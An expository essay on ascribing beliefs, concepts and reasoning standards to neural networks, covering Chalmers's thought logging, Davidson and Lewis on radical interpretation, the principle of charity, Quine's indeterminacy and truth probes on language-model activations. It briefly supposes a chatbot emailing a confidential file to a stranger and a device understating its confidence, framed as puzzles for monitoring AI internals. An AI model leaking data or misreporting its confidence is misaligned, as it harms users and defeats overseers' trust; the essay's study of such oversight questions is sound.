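# Ascribing beliefs, concepts and reasoning standards to neural networks

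## What it means to ascribe beliefs, concepts and reasoning standards to a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a training process adjusts. Researchers often describe these networks in words that people use about each other, writing that a network believes a statement, has a concept, or reasons by a rule. An ascription is a claim that a system has a particular belief, concept or reasoning standard (a norm by which it treats some considerations as good grounds for a conclusion and others as bad).

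Most claims about a network's beliefs, concepts or reasoning standards come from interpretability research. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) uses "interpretability" to mean explaining what AI systems do in terms a human can understand. Behavioural interpretability uses only inputs and outputs, while mechanistic interpretability looks at the internal mechanisms. Philosophers have long studied the similar problem of how to work out what a speaker thinks from observable facts about the speaker.

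### How a language model works

Many current ascriptions concern large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) describe the usual design in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. At first, the embedding for "cat" in "The cat sat on the" carries information about that word but not about its neighbours.

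The embeddings then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every embedding with information from earlier tokens, so the numbers for "sat" may reflect that "cat" was the subject. A small network then refines the result and passes it to the next layer. The model uses the last layer's numbers for the final token to compute a probability for every possible next token, with a high probability for "mat" and a very low one for "aardvark". For a text of n tokens, these probabilities are written P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ) and sum to 1. To write a reply, the program picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

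The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer does. In the first phase of training, the model receives existing text, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In a second phase, fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input, and each new input produces new ones.

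A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that researchers treat as standing for something. It seldom corresponds to a single unit. Many researchers suppose that networks represent features as directions spread over many units and almost at right angles to one another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that people use the word "feature" both for the pattern inside the network and for the thing outside it. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle and the thing the content, so if a direction in activation space stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is the content.

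Researchers mostly use probes and interventions to find out what content a vehicle has. A probe is a small separate model trained to predict some property from the network's activations. An intervention is a change made to activations or weights to see how the output changes. Kenneth Li and colleagues used both in a 2023 experiment. They trained a network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes on its activations then classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

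That suggests the network represents the board, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out another possibility. The activations might hold only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello in its own training to work out the board from them. So Li's team edited the activations, in effect changing the colour of a piece, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is much better evidence that the network itself uses the information. It doesn't show that the network relies only on a board model, however, and in 2024 Lin and colleagues found that Othello-GPT also uses a collection of rules of thumb.

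### Concepts, beliefs and standards in a chess program

A chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations may have the concept of a fork, a move that attacks two enemy pieces at once. It may believe that moving its queen to f8 wins the game. And it may treat the results of its search as better grounds for choosing a move than the total value of the pieces each side has left.

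These are quite different ascriptions, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. The program can have the concept of a fork while looking at a position that contains none. Two programs can agree that queen to f8 wins although one of them searched ahead and the other just counted pieces. To tell those two apart, a researcher needs a position where the grounds conflict, say one where the search finds a forced checkmate that costs a queen. The first program gives up the queen and the second keeps it. (Whether a pattern like this amounts to a standard or is only a regularity in the program's play is a further question.)

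The belief about f8 is a propositional attitude, a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. The proposition is what can be true or false, here that queen to f8 wins, and on one standard view it is a structure made of concepts. The attitude is the system's relation to the proposition. Attitudes can come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Utility is the rough counterpart for desire, though only comparisons between utilities mean much. Supposing differs from both believing and wanting. A program can work out what would follow if it lost a rook without expecting the loss or aiming at it.

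Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, which a person has even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a network's occurrent attitudes would be in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. The chess program's judgement about f8 would then be in its activations during this move, and its standing belief that forks tend to win material would be in its weights.

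### Conceptual and propositional interpretability

Some mechanistic work is about the algorithms a network runs, and other work is about what its internal states represent. Within the second kind, Chalmers's main distinction is between conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, and propositional interpretability, which identifies its propositional attitudes.

Knowing which concepts are active in a system does not tell you which proposition it represents. Suppose a monitoring tool reports that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. As Chalmers points out, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", since both concepts occur in both. Detecting negation as well would not be enough, because order also matters. The concepts *knight*, *queen* and *attack* are active whether the knight attacks the queen or the queen attacks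 the knight.

Knowing which proposition a network represents is not enough to tell whether the network believes it, has it as a goal, or is only supposing it. An AI system that believes a demographic group is often denied loans may have learned something true about the world, but one that has this outcome as a goal is dangerous. Williams and colleagues make the same point by contrasting the belief that the house is on fire with the intention that it should be. In the chess program, a representation of *I lose my queen next move* could be a prediction the program is trying to avert, a supposition within its search, or a sacrifice it is aiming for.

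Researchers have made some progress on the step from concepts to propositions. In 2024 Feng and colleagues trained one probe to identify names, another to identify countries, and a third to detect which name and country the network had bound together. Combining the three gave propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers finds this suggestive but far from open-ended, because the researchers must decide in advance what kinds of proposition to look for. The method also deals only with belief-like states and gives no obvious way to find a goal.

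What he would like to have eventually is thought logging: a system that takes the computational facts about an AI system, with relevant facts about its environment, and lists the system's propositional attitudes over time. His own example is a chess log with four entries, which in slightly different words are:

- Goal: to win this game.
- Judgement, with credence 0.8: queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: to play queen to f8.
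- Action: queen to f8.

A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the list would never end. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only occurrent attitudes, logging only the most significant ones, or letting a user search for attitudes of a certain kind.

Reason logging would add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to produce. In the chess log, one link would run from the judgement about f8 to the goal of playing the move, and ideally another would connect the judgement to whatever supported it. This is the part that bears on reasoning standards, because the four entries above are the same for a program that searched and a program that counted pieces, and only the links would differ. Mechanism logging, a further extension, would name the internal machinery behind each attitude.

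Nobody has built a general thought logger, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. Some newer tools at least produce output in the right form. Goldstein and Levinstein describe activation oracles, which are language models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to take another network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Because the answers are sentences, they can express propositions and even attitudes, which a list of active features can't. Researchers still have to check by other means whether the answers are true of the network.

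Chalmers uses what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind, to avoid the objection that networks have no minds and so believe nothing. In this generalized sense, even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70. This approach seems reasonable because it lets research continue without first settling what minds are, though it makes the ascriptions weaker. A chess program that has a goal in this sense may or may not have anything much like human desire, and Chalmers treats that question as a separate project.

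### The problem of radical interpretation

Thought logging is a modern version of what philosophers call radical interpretation, the problem of working out a system's beliefs, desires and meanings with none of them known in advance. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and nothing else. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what each particle in his body is doing, his physical history, and what causes what. The problem is to work out from these facts Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis wants the beliefs and desires expressed both in our language and in Karl's, because these are different pieces of information until we understand Karl's language.

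Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not proposing a practical procedure. He assumed that two Karls exactly alike in their physical facts, P, could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean. Our common-sense theory of persons connects the two sets of facts. It consists of many platitudes about how beliefs and desires normally relate to each other, to perception and to action. These platitudes include a principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to assume that the interpreted system is largely right, coherent or reasonable.

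The task is much closer to being practical for a network. Chalmers replaces P with the computational facts: the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Researchers can know nearly all of these. They can also rerun the same network under changed conditions, which nobody can do with Karl.

Lewis was replying to Donald Davidson, who introduced the problem under this name in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). As Chalmers sums up the difference, Davidson's interpreter has only the behavioural facts to go on. Davidson's reason, in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), is that the evidence must be available to someone who doesn't understand the language, and so can't include detailed information about the speaker's beliefs and intentions. The interpreter therefore needs a single theory of both beliefs and meanings. In Lewis's finer description, Davidson starts from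 Karl's beliefs as expressed in Karl's own language (roughly, the sentences Karl accepts) and solves for what those sentences mean and what Karl thereby believes. Lewis regards this as one part of his own problem, and suspects that taken alone it has many incompatible answers.

So Davidson's interpreter of the chess program would have its moves and any text it produces, and Lewis's would also have its activations. Surprisingly, though, the constraints Lewis lists use P mainly for Karl's behaviour and the history of evidence Karl has met. Lewis lets the interpreter look inside Karl's head but doesn't say much about what to look for there.

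Two views of belief address this question. Interpretationism, which Goldstein and Levinstein associate with Davidson and Daniel Dennett, is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make rational sense of what it does. No particular kind of internal state is necessary. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson accepts that if several sets of beliefs make equally good sense of a person, there is no further fact about which set is correct. Representationalism, held by Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, is the view that having a belief requires an internal state that carries the belief's content and plays the causal role of belief.

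If a second chess program made exactly the same moves as the first by looking up each position in an impossibly large table, a plain interpretationist would have to ascribe the same beliefs to both. A representationalist could say that only the first believes that queen to f8 wins, provided that only the first has a state with that content that helps produce the move.

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists to judge whether a language model has beliefs, because researchers have complete access to its internals. Interpretationists have to make sense of behaviour that may change when a user rewords a question. Goldstein and Levinstein's main worry is that, on either view, a state that represents something but does not consistently guide what the model does may not be a belief.

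### Information and use as guides to content

Chalmers groups the main accounts of what makes an internal state about forks, rather than knights or captures, under two principles. On the first, what a state represents depends on the information it carries, and so on what causes it. On the second, it depends on how the system uses the state, and so on the state's effects.

Goldstein and Levinstein report that, for Dretske, a state s carries the information that p only if, under suitable background conditions, P(p | s) = 1. Looser definitions require only that s make p more probable (P(p | s) > P(p)). But a theory of content has to allow for mistakes. If the state could occur only when there was a fork on the board, the program could never wrongly represent one. Dretske's solution is that what the state indicated towards the end of the learning period determines its content, so a later false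 alarm counts as a misrepresentation.

Probes test for information and interventions test for use, and researchers want both because each can leave open what a pattern represents. Suppose some pattern in the chess program's activations appears whenever there is a fork. If most forks in the training games came from knights, the pattern may also correlate with a knight far up the board, and a probe that does well on similar games won't distinguish the two. If a researcher strengthens the pattern in a position without a fork and the program starts playing as if it could win a piece, that is evidence of use, but the same moves would make sense if the pattern stood for an undefended piece. Chalmers reports that information seems to work well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, while use does better with abstract concepts but often fails to single out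 one content. Philosophers increasingly appeal to both.

A system's behavior is not enough to tell its beliefs from its desires. According to the classic principle about use, a system desires p, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring p about if its beliefs were true. An interpreter who knows neither the beliefs nor the desires can therefore explain the same action with different combinations of the two. If a chess program plays queen to f8, it may want to win and believe that the move wins, or it may want to lose and believe that the move loses. Even a long record of strong play fits the second explanation, provided the interpreter accepts that the program is wrong about chess every time. A probe might find a state that correlates with positions the program is in fact winning, but to read that state as a belief that it is winning, the interpreter must already assume that the program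 is mostly right about such things.

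## How the principle of charity selects an interpretation

Different combinations of beliefs and desires could explain a chess program's moves. Similarly, different combinations of beliefs and meanings could explain what a sincere speaker says. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" while rain is falling. He may believe that it is raining and use the sentence to mean that, but he would say the same words if he believed it was snowing and used them to mean that it was snowing. An interpreter who knew either Kurt's belief or his meaning could work out the other, but a radical interpreter knows neither.

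Davidson's solution, in *Radical Interpretation* and *Belief and the Basis of Meaning*, is to hold belief fixed. The interpreter assumes that Kurt mostly agrees with her about the things around them, works out what his sentences would then have to mean, and afterwards revises the beliefs she ascribed to him. This assumption of agreement is the principle of charity.

### Davidson's procedure

The interpreter's evidence is which sentences Kurt holds true, and when. She can often tell that someone holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. *Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas, 2023) describes how she might start by treating every utterance as sincere, then drop the doubtful cases, such as those where the listeners laugh.

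The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* uses the same German sentence to set out the next steps. After some observation, the interpreter has evidence of this form:

- Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at time t if and only if it is raining near Kurt at t.

This is only a regularity in Kurt's behaviour. Charity takes her from there to a claim about meaning. If Kurt is usually right about the weather, he holds the sentence true in roughly the circumstances in which it is true, so she adopts a hypothesis:

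- "Es regnet" is true in Kurt's language if and only if it is raining.

Davidson wants a theory that yields a line like this for every sentence of the language, from a limited set of facts about its words. A line can be true and still be useless. For example, "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, simply because the sentence is true and grass is green. The interpreter rejects this line by looking at other sentences with the same words. Kurt uses "Schnee" around snow and not around grass, and he applies "weiss" to white things.

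The interpreter then revises the beliefs she has ascribed. In Siantonas's example, someone on the far side of a room says "Es regnet" on a cloudy day because condensation is running down the window. Kurt, who is standing beside the window, disagrees. Rather than abandon her hypothesis about what the sentence means, the interpreter can more simply ascribe a false belief to the person across the room, whose mistake is easy to understand.

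Lewis reconstructs the whole procedure in five steps, applied to his own subject, Karl, and extended to cover desires:

1. Ascribe beliefs to Karl provisionally, using charity.
2. Use those beliefs to set aside the occasions when Karl has a reason to deceive or to keep a secret. On the rest, take what he is disposed to say as what he believes, in his own words.
3. Work out what his sentences mean and revise the ascribed beliefs at the same time, balancing charity against the demand that the rules of his language be reasonably simple.
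4. Work out his desires from everything he does, given the revised beliefs.
5. Check whether the revisions would have changed the result of step 2. If so, go back there and repeat.

Lewis doubts that this is adequate, because it relies so heavily on speech and too little on what Karl's other behaviour reveals about his beliefs. He would rather infer Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all his behaviour and all the evidence he has met, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then work out what Karl's words mean. Only Lewis's order works for a chess program, which has no language to interpret. A chatbot does little except produce text, so the two orders use much the same evidence. Step 2 is then awkward, because the interpreter needs to know something about the chatbot's aims before she can treat its sentences as statements of its beliefs.

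Lewis connects attitudes to action with a rationalization principle. Of all the things Karl could have done, the one he did should have the highest expected utility according to the beliefs and desires the interpreter ascribes. If P(s) is Karl's credence that the world is in state s, and U(a, s) is the utility for him of doing a in that state, then the expected utility of a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s),

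summed over the possible states.

### Agreement, coherence and shared errors

Neil Wilson introduced the phrase "principle of charity" in 1959 for the narrower problem of deciding whom a name refers to. As Siantonas explains, Wilson imagines a man named Charles who uses the name "Caesar" in five sentences. Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died on the Ides of March, was addicted to a Latin construction called the ablative absolute, and was married to Boudica. The first four statements are true of Julius Caesar, and the last is true of someone else. Wilson's rule is to choose the person who makes as many of Charles's statements true as possible, so "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar and Charles is wrong about the marriage. This is truth charity, which favors the interpretation that makes most of the system's beliefs true in the interpreter's judgment.

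W. V. O. Quine cited Wilson in *Word and Object* (1960), but his own rule was mainly a warning against ascribing silly beliefs to people. He applied it first to logical words. If adding a word to a sentence that a speaker accepts always makes him reject it, the word means "not". If a word joins two sentences and the speaker accepts the result only when he accepts both, it means "and". A translation is probably bad if it has a whole community repeatedly accepting plain contradictions.

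This is a requirement of coherence, which concerns how a speaker's beliefs fit together, not whether they fit the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides Davidson's charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. Coherence isn't enough by itself, because a chess program could be perfectly coherent even if it wanted to lose and was wrong in every position about who was winning.

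Davidson's main argument for also requiring true beliefs is that we can't tell what a belief is about without them. Siantonas gives the example of someone who says there is milk in the fridge. She may be wrong, but we can recognize her mistake as one about milk only because she is right about much else. If she didn't believe that there is a fridge in the house, that fridges are cold, or that milk needs to stay cold, we would have little reason to think she was talking about milk and a fridge at all.

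Davidson even suggested that perhaps nobody has ever really believed that the earth is flat, since people so wrong about it may not have been thinking of the earth. Siantonas finds this unconvincing, and it does seem wrong. Before anyone had good evidence that the earth was round, believing it flat was a reasonable mistake, and Aristotle argued against particular philosophers who made it. Davidson did allow for intelligible errors, and within his 1973 paper he moved from maximizing agreement to optimizing it, but he still used truth as the main guide.

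Richard Grandy focused on reasonable mistakes. In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), he imagines Paul arriving at a party and saying, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of Paul is drinking a martini but isn't a philosopher. Another man, in the garden where Paul can't see him, is a philosopher and has a martini. Under truth charity, Paul is talking about the man in the garden, because that makes his sentence true. But Paul is obviously talking about the man in front of him, and is wrong. Grandy's principle of humanity gives this result because in Paul's place we would have no beliefs about the garden, but might easily mistake the man in front of us for a philosopher.

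Lewis builds the same idea into his version of charity. The interpreter shouldn't ascribe to Karl those of her beliefs that he has had no reason to share, and should ascribe to him the errors she would have made with his evidence and training. More exactly, there must be some inductive method M, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, such that

- M applied to our evidence gives approximately our beliefs, and
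- M applied to Karl's evidence gives approximately the beliefs we ascribe to Karl.

Another requirement, humanity charity, is that we and Karl share a set of basic values that gives roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly his desires when combined with his beliefs.

Lewis says "approximately" because training can change the method and the values themselves. Karl may have learned to avoid hasty generalizations, for example, or to like raw eel. If we don't know what these effects are, Lewis suggests ignoring them and not applying the principle too strictly. Ignoring them seems a modest idealization for a person, but it is a much larger one for a network, because training sets nearly all of the network's adjustable numbers, and with them most of whatever inductive method it has.

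### The rain and the sprinkler

Suppose a device beside a window signals 100 times, 90 of them when it is raining and 10 when a garden sprinkler is spraying the window. The rest of the time, it is silent. Assume that the signal expresses a belief in the generalized sense that doesn't require a mind.

The device has 10 false beliefs if we interpret it as believing that it is raining, and none if we interpret it as believing that water is falling outside, so truth charity favours the second interpretation.

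Humanity charity takes the device's evidence into account. Suppose that the device can detect only drops on the glass, and that there were no sprinklers where it learned to signal. In its place, we too would have taken the sprinkler for rain and made all 10 errors, so they don't count against the rain reading. They don't count in its favour either, because on the water reading the device makes no errors that need excusing. Humanity charity therefore permits the rain reading without requiring it, but rules out a perverse reading on which the signal means that it is not raining.

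| What the signal expresses | False beliefs | False beliefs we would not have had in its place |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining | 10 | 0 |
| Water is falling outside | 0 | 0 |
| It is not raining | 90 | 90 |

Counting false beliefs also rewards vague interpretations. "Something is happening outside" would also be true on all 100 occasions. Davidson's "if and only if" helps rule this out, because a device that signals whenever something happens outside should also signal when a dog runs past, and this one doesn't. But "water is hitting the glass" fits the signals as well as "water is falling outside", at least until a sprinkler waters the lawn without reaching the window.

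It would help more to change the device's evidence, for example by giving it a camera that shows the sprinkler. If the device then stops signalling although the glass is still wet, the rain reading makes good sense of this, because the device has discovered its mistake, like someone who walks over to the window and sees condensation. On the water reading, its silence would be a new error. If it keeps signalling with the sprinkler in plain view, then on the rain reading it is making a mistake we would not make ourselves, and humanity charity starts to favour the water reading. It also matters what the signal does. If it cancels the watering of the whole garden for the day, that makes sense as a response to rain but very little sense as a response to a few minutes of spray on one window.

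Davidson discusses a similar choice about a man who applies the word "blue" to emeralds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his interpreter may say that he means green by "blue" and has a true belief about emeralds, or that he means blue by "blue" and has a false one. Davidson thinks nothing in the world makes either interpretation the right one, and that the interpreter need only choose one and keep to it. That may be too quick, since the word the man uses for other green things, such as grass, could be evidence for one interpretation over the other.

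### Whether charity is a method or part of what belief is

An interpreter may use charity as a working assumption that sometimes misleads her, or she may think that fitting a charitable interpretation is part of what makes a state a belief. Suppose a network's internal states work much as beliefs do, but we would judge nearly all of them false. If charity is only a method, a charitable interpretation of this network is mistaken, and other evidence could in principle correct it. On the second view, such a network is impossible. Any network that seems to fit the description must have states with some other content, or else it has no beliefs.

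Quine's rule was a method, and Siantonas compares it to David Hume's argument that false testimony is always more likely than a miracle. Similarly, a linguist's mistranslation is more likely than a logical blunder by an entire community. This is a judgement of probability about people, so anyone who applies the rule to a network needs separate grounds for thinking its blunders are equally unlikely. Grandy's reason was also practical, because he wanted to ascribe beliefs and desires in order to predict behaviour, and we can't predict anything from attitudes that fit together too bizarrely.

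Lewis thought that his constraints come close to defining belief. Something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to our common-sense theory of persons. Lewis considered it a separate, empirical claim that nearly every human being has such a system, and thought it so well confirmed that we take it for granted. We have no comparable confirmation that networks have such systems. On Lewis's view, then, we may search for a network's beliefs and find that no set of beliefs fits well enough.

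(Lewis also came to think he had stated the problem too narrowly. As Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, put it, asking only about Karl would have been right if Karl were a unique being. That raises a question about networks too, because it isn't clear whether a network's "kind" is everything with the same design, or only those with similar training.)

Davidson made an even stronger claim, quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *conceptual schemes*, that "belief is in its nature veridical", meaning that beliefs tend by their nature to be true. He reasoned that whatever normally causes a speaker to hold a sentence true also gives the sentence its meaning, so a speaker whose sentences mostly get their meaning this way can't be mostly wrong.

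McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that this proves too much, because if interpretation were inherently charitable, sceptical worries such as whether there is an external world could not arise, which he thinks absurd. His main example, which Siantonas sets out, is a brain in a vat that receives all its experience from electrodes. When the brain announces that there is a round red thing in front of it, the normal cause is an electrode sending a certain voltage into its visual area. Under Davidson's procedure, the announcement therefore seems to be a true statement about voltage. McGinn finds this incredible, partly because an ordinary person's brain could be in the same state while that person looked at a tomato. He would interpret the brain as trusting its experience, and so as mistaken nearly all the time.

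Davidson could accept the conclusion that McGinn calls absurd, since he offered his account of interpretation as an argument against scepticism. They therefore disagree about whether massive error is possible, and examples like the brain in the vat are unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks it isn't. McGinn also says that a being that systematically distrusts its own experience might exist even though nobody could interpret it, and this point seems harder to answer. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* likewise questions Davidson's arguments from the interpreter's position to the nature of belief. An interpreter has to assume agreement in order to begin, but that does not by itself show that the agreement exists.

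### Curry's dilemma about norms

If charity is part of what belief is, an interpretationist still has to say which norm of interpretation determines what someone believes. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) distinguishes three answers. For Davidson, people believe what the interpretation that makes them most intelligible ascribes to them. For Dennett, they believe what the interpretation most useful for prediction ascribes to them. For Bruno Mölder, they believe what competent members of a community would ascribe to them by their shared standards.

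Curry gives the example of a Catholic parishioner who asks sceptical questions about the resurrection at Bible study, but goes to Mass every Sunday and recites the creed. Her deacon says she doesn't believe that Jesus rose from the dead, and her priest says she does. They agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, and differ only in which pattern of behaviour and feeling they count as that belief. The priest puts weight on taking part in the life of the Church, and the deacon on accepting its teaching without argument.

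Curry thinks studies of how people ascribe beliefs suggest that such differences are common. Cultures vary in how many words they have for mental states and in how their children learn to talk about minds. People use more detailed models for members of their own group than for outsiders. Besides predicting and explaining behaviour, people ascribe beliefs to judge others, regulate others' behaviour and manage their own reputations. There is no reason to expect one way of ascribing beliefs to be best for all these purposes.

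Interpretationists must then either stop claiming that belief depends on norms of interpretation or say that it depends on different norms in different contexts. Curry argues that, on the second option, what someone believes may vary with who is ascribing the belief. He prefers to give up the norms. On his view, an ascription is correct if the person has the pattern of dispositions that the ascriber identifies with the belief. The priest and the deacon are therefore both right, though either could be wrong about a parishioner who lacked the pattern he had in mind.

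Functionalists identify a belief with an internal state that plays a certain role. Most would reply that there is one fact about the parishioner's state and that at least one of the two men is wrong about it. Curry partly agrees. He thinks the beliefs people ascribe to each other in daily life depend on the ascriber, but the cognitive states that psychologists study do not. He also thinks conflicts are usually small, because imitation, teaching and social pressure make people's models of belief very similar.

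Networks might produce more such conflicts. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers that a file is confidential, then emails it to a stranger. Someone checking what the chatbot knows may say it believes the file is confidential, while someone predicting what it will do next may say it doesn't. If Curry is right, they may not disagree about the facts, and each should say which pattern they mean.

### Quine's gavagai

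These disputes are about which norm to apply, but Quine argued that even an agreed method leaves the interpretation open. In *Word and Object*, a linguist meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". When the linguist tries the word on other occasions, the speaker assents if there is a rabbit and dissents if there is an owl, so the linguist translates it as "rabbit".

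But whenever a rabbit is present, so are attached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. "Gavagai" could mean any of these, and the speaker would assent and dissent on exactly the same occasions. The linguist might point to the ear and then to the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But to ask this, she needs the speaker's expression for "is the same as". If that expression means "is part of the same rabbit as", he will say yes even if "gavagai" means a rabbit part. Some philosophers, including Gareth Evans and Fodor, have tried to refine this kind of test so that it settles what the word means. Christopher Hookway thinks it can't, because a translator can always adjust the rest of the translation to fit.

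Quine also had a more general argument, which applies to whole sentences. Scientists can usually build more than one theory to fit the same evidence. Suppose theories A and B make all the same predictions, and two linguists both accept A. One might still interpret a foreign scientist as believing A while the other interprets her as believing B. Everything she would accept or reject in response to observation fits both interpretations.

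Noam Chomsky objected that this is only the normal uncertainty of science. Physicists can also have rival theories that fit the evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no physical facts. Quine replied that translation is different because, even after we accept a theory of nature that settles the physical facts, those facts may allow two rival translations, and then no further fact makes either one correct. This conclusion depends on his assumption that the relevant physical facts are facts about observable verbal behaviour. Interpretability researchers have good reason to reject that assumption, since they can also observe activations. The extra evidence may still not leave only one interpretation, given Chalmers's point that use often fails to single out one content.

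Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He thought that the meanings of whole sentences don't determine how to divide the sentences into meaningful parts. He also thought that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit all the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and it is more a research policy than an argument.

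### Whether a thought log would reflect the interpreter's choices

The 2026 conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies the problem to thought logging, Chalmers's proposal to keep a running list of an AI system's attitudes. If several incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there may be no single list to recover. The log's contents will then depend partly on choices the interpreter made before starting. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or find constraints strict enough to pick out one set of attitudes.

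The abstract gives no example of two such logs for an actual system, but small examples are easy to construct. Suppose that the device by the window can also close it. Closing it keeps rain out but makes the room stuffy in dry weather, a harm of size c. In one log, the device has a credence of 0.8 that it is raining, and the harm of rain coming in is 1. To maximize expected utility, the device should close the window when 0.8 × 1 is greater than 0.2 × c, which is when c is less than 4. In another log, the credence is 0.5 and the harm of rain is 4. The device should then close the window when 0.5 × 4 is greater than 0.5 × c, which is again when c is less than 4, so no choice about the window can distinguish the two logs.

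An interpreter who offers the device a prize for betting correctly on rain can learn its credence only if the device values the prize equally in wet and dry weather. That is an assumption about its desires. Lewis's charity about values would supply it, since we would value the prize equally in both. The number in the log would then depend partly on the interpreter's decision to treat the device as like us.

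Dennett replies that such worries hardly ever matter. He grants that two interpretations could both predict a person's behaviour reliably over the long run and still disagree about some crucial cases, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them correct. But he calls this possibility "practically negligible". Davidson compares rival interpretations to temperature scales. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius, but there is still a fact about when it freezes. Similarly, he thinks there is always a correct answer about whether someone has a certain attitude, whichever scheme the interpreter uses.

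The comparison works well when a rule converts one interpretation into the other. In Davidson's example, "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. As long as each interpreter sticks to one scheme, every sentence keeps its truth value and nobody is misled. The two logs for the window can be converted in the same way, so an engineer who only needs to know when the window will close can use either.

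However, one log puts the device's confidence that it is raining at 0.8, and the other puts it at 0.5. An interpretationist can say that both describe the same pattern of choices, and that there is no more to being sure than that pattern. A representationalist will look inside the device for a state that functions as a credence, and will expect at most one of the numbers to match it. The same problem affects judgements of honesty. If the device tells its owner that there is a 50% chance of rain, it is telling the truth according to the 0.5 log and understating its confidence according to the 0.8 log, although both logs predict the same report and the same use of the window.

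## Reading beliefs from a network's activations

A representationalist would look for a credence inside the window device to find out which of its two logs is right. Language model researchers have mostly looked for something simpler, an internal difference between statements a model takes to be true and statements it takes to be false.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why it makes sense to look for a language model's beliefs inside the network. A forecaster whose pay depends on her accuracy has a reason to report her real credences, but a language model can't receive the pay, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. Researchers can, however, read and edit every number in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein want to find an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true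 or false, or with some degree of confidence, and then uses that mark to work out what to write.

### How to train and test a truth probe

The usual tool is a probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) start with 1,594 statements, half true and half false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They run each statement through Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model with 32 layers, and record the 4,096 numbers a given layer produces for the final full stop. They choose the full stop because self-attention lets the last token carry information about the whole sentence. They train the probe on 70% of the statements and test it on the rest.

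Let h be the list of numbers for one statement, after subtracting the average over all the training statements. The probe computes

p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The probe receives only h, not the sentence itself. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in w and adds up the results. The function σ turns that total into a probability p. For example, if h had two numbers instead of 4,096, with w = (2, −1) and h = (1, 0.5), the total would be 1.5 and p would be about 0.82. Training adjusts w until p is high for statements labelled true and low for statements labelled false, and the resulting w is the truth direction for that layer.

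Researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher p than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A score near 0 means the probe separates the two groups very well but gives the false statements the higher p. On simple statements about cities, Poulis and colleagues' probes are almost perfect from layer 4 onwards.

A high score shows that the activations contain information that separates these true statements from these false ones. It doesn't show that the information is about truth, or that the model does anything with it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

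- Accuracy: it is mostly right on statements where we expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it fits together logically, and it doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model draws on it, in the way it would draw on a belief, to produce its output.

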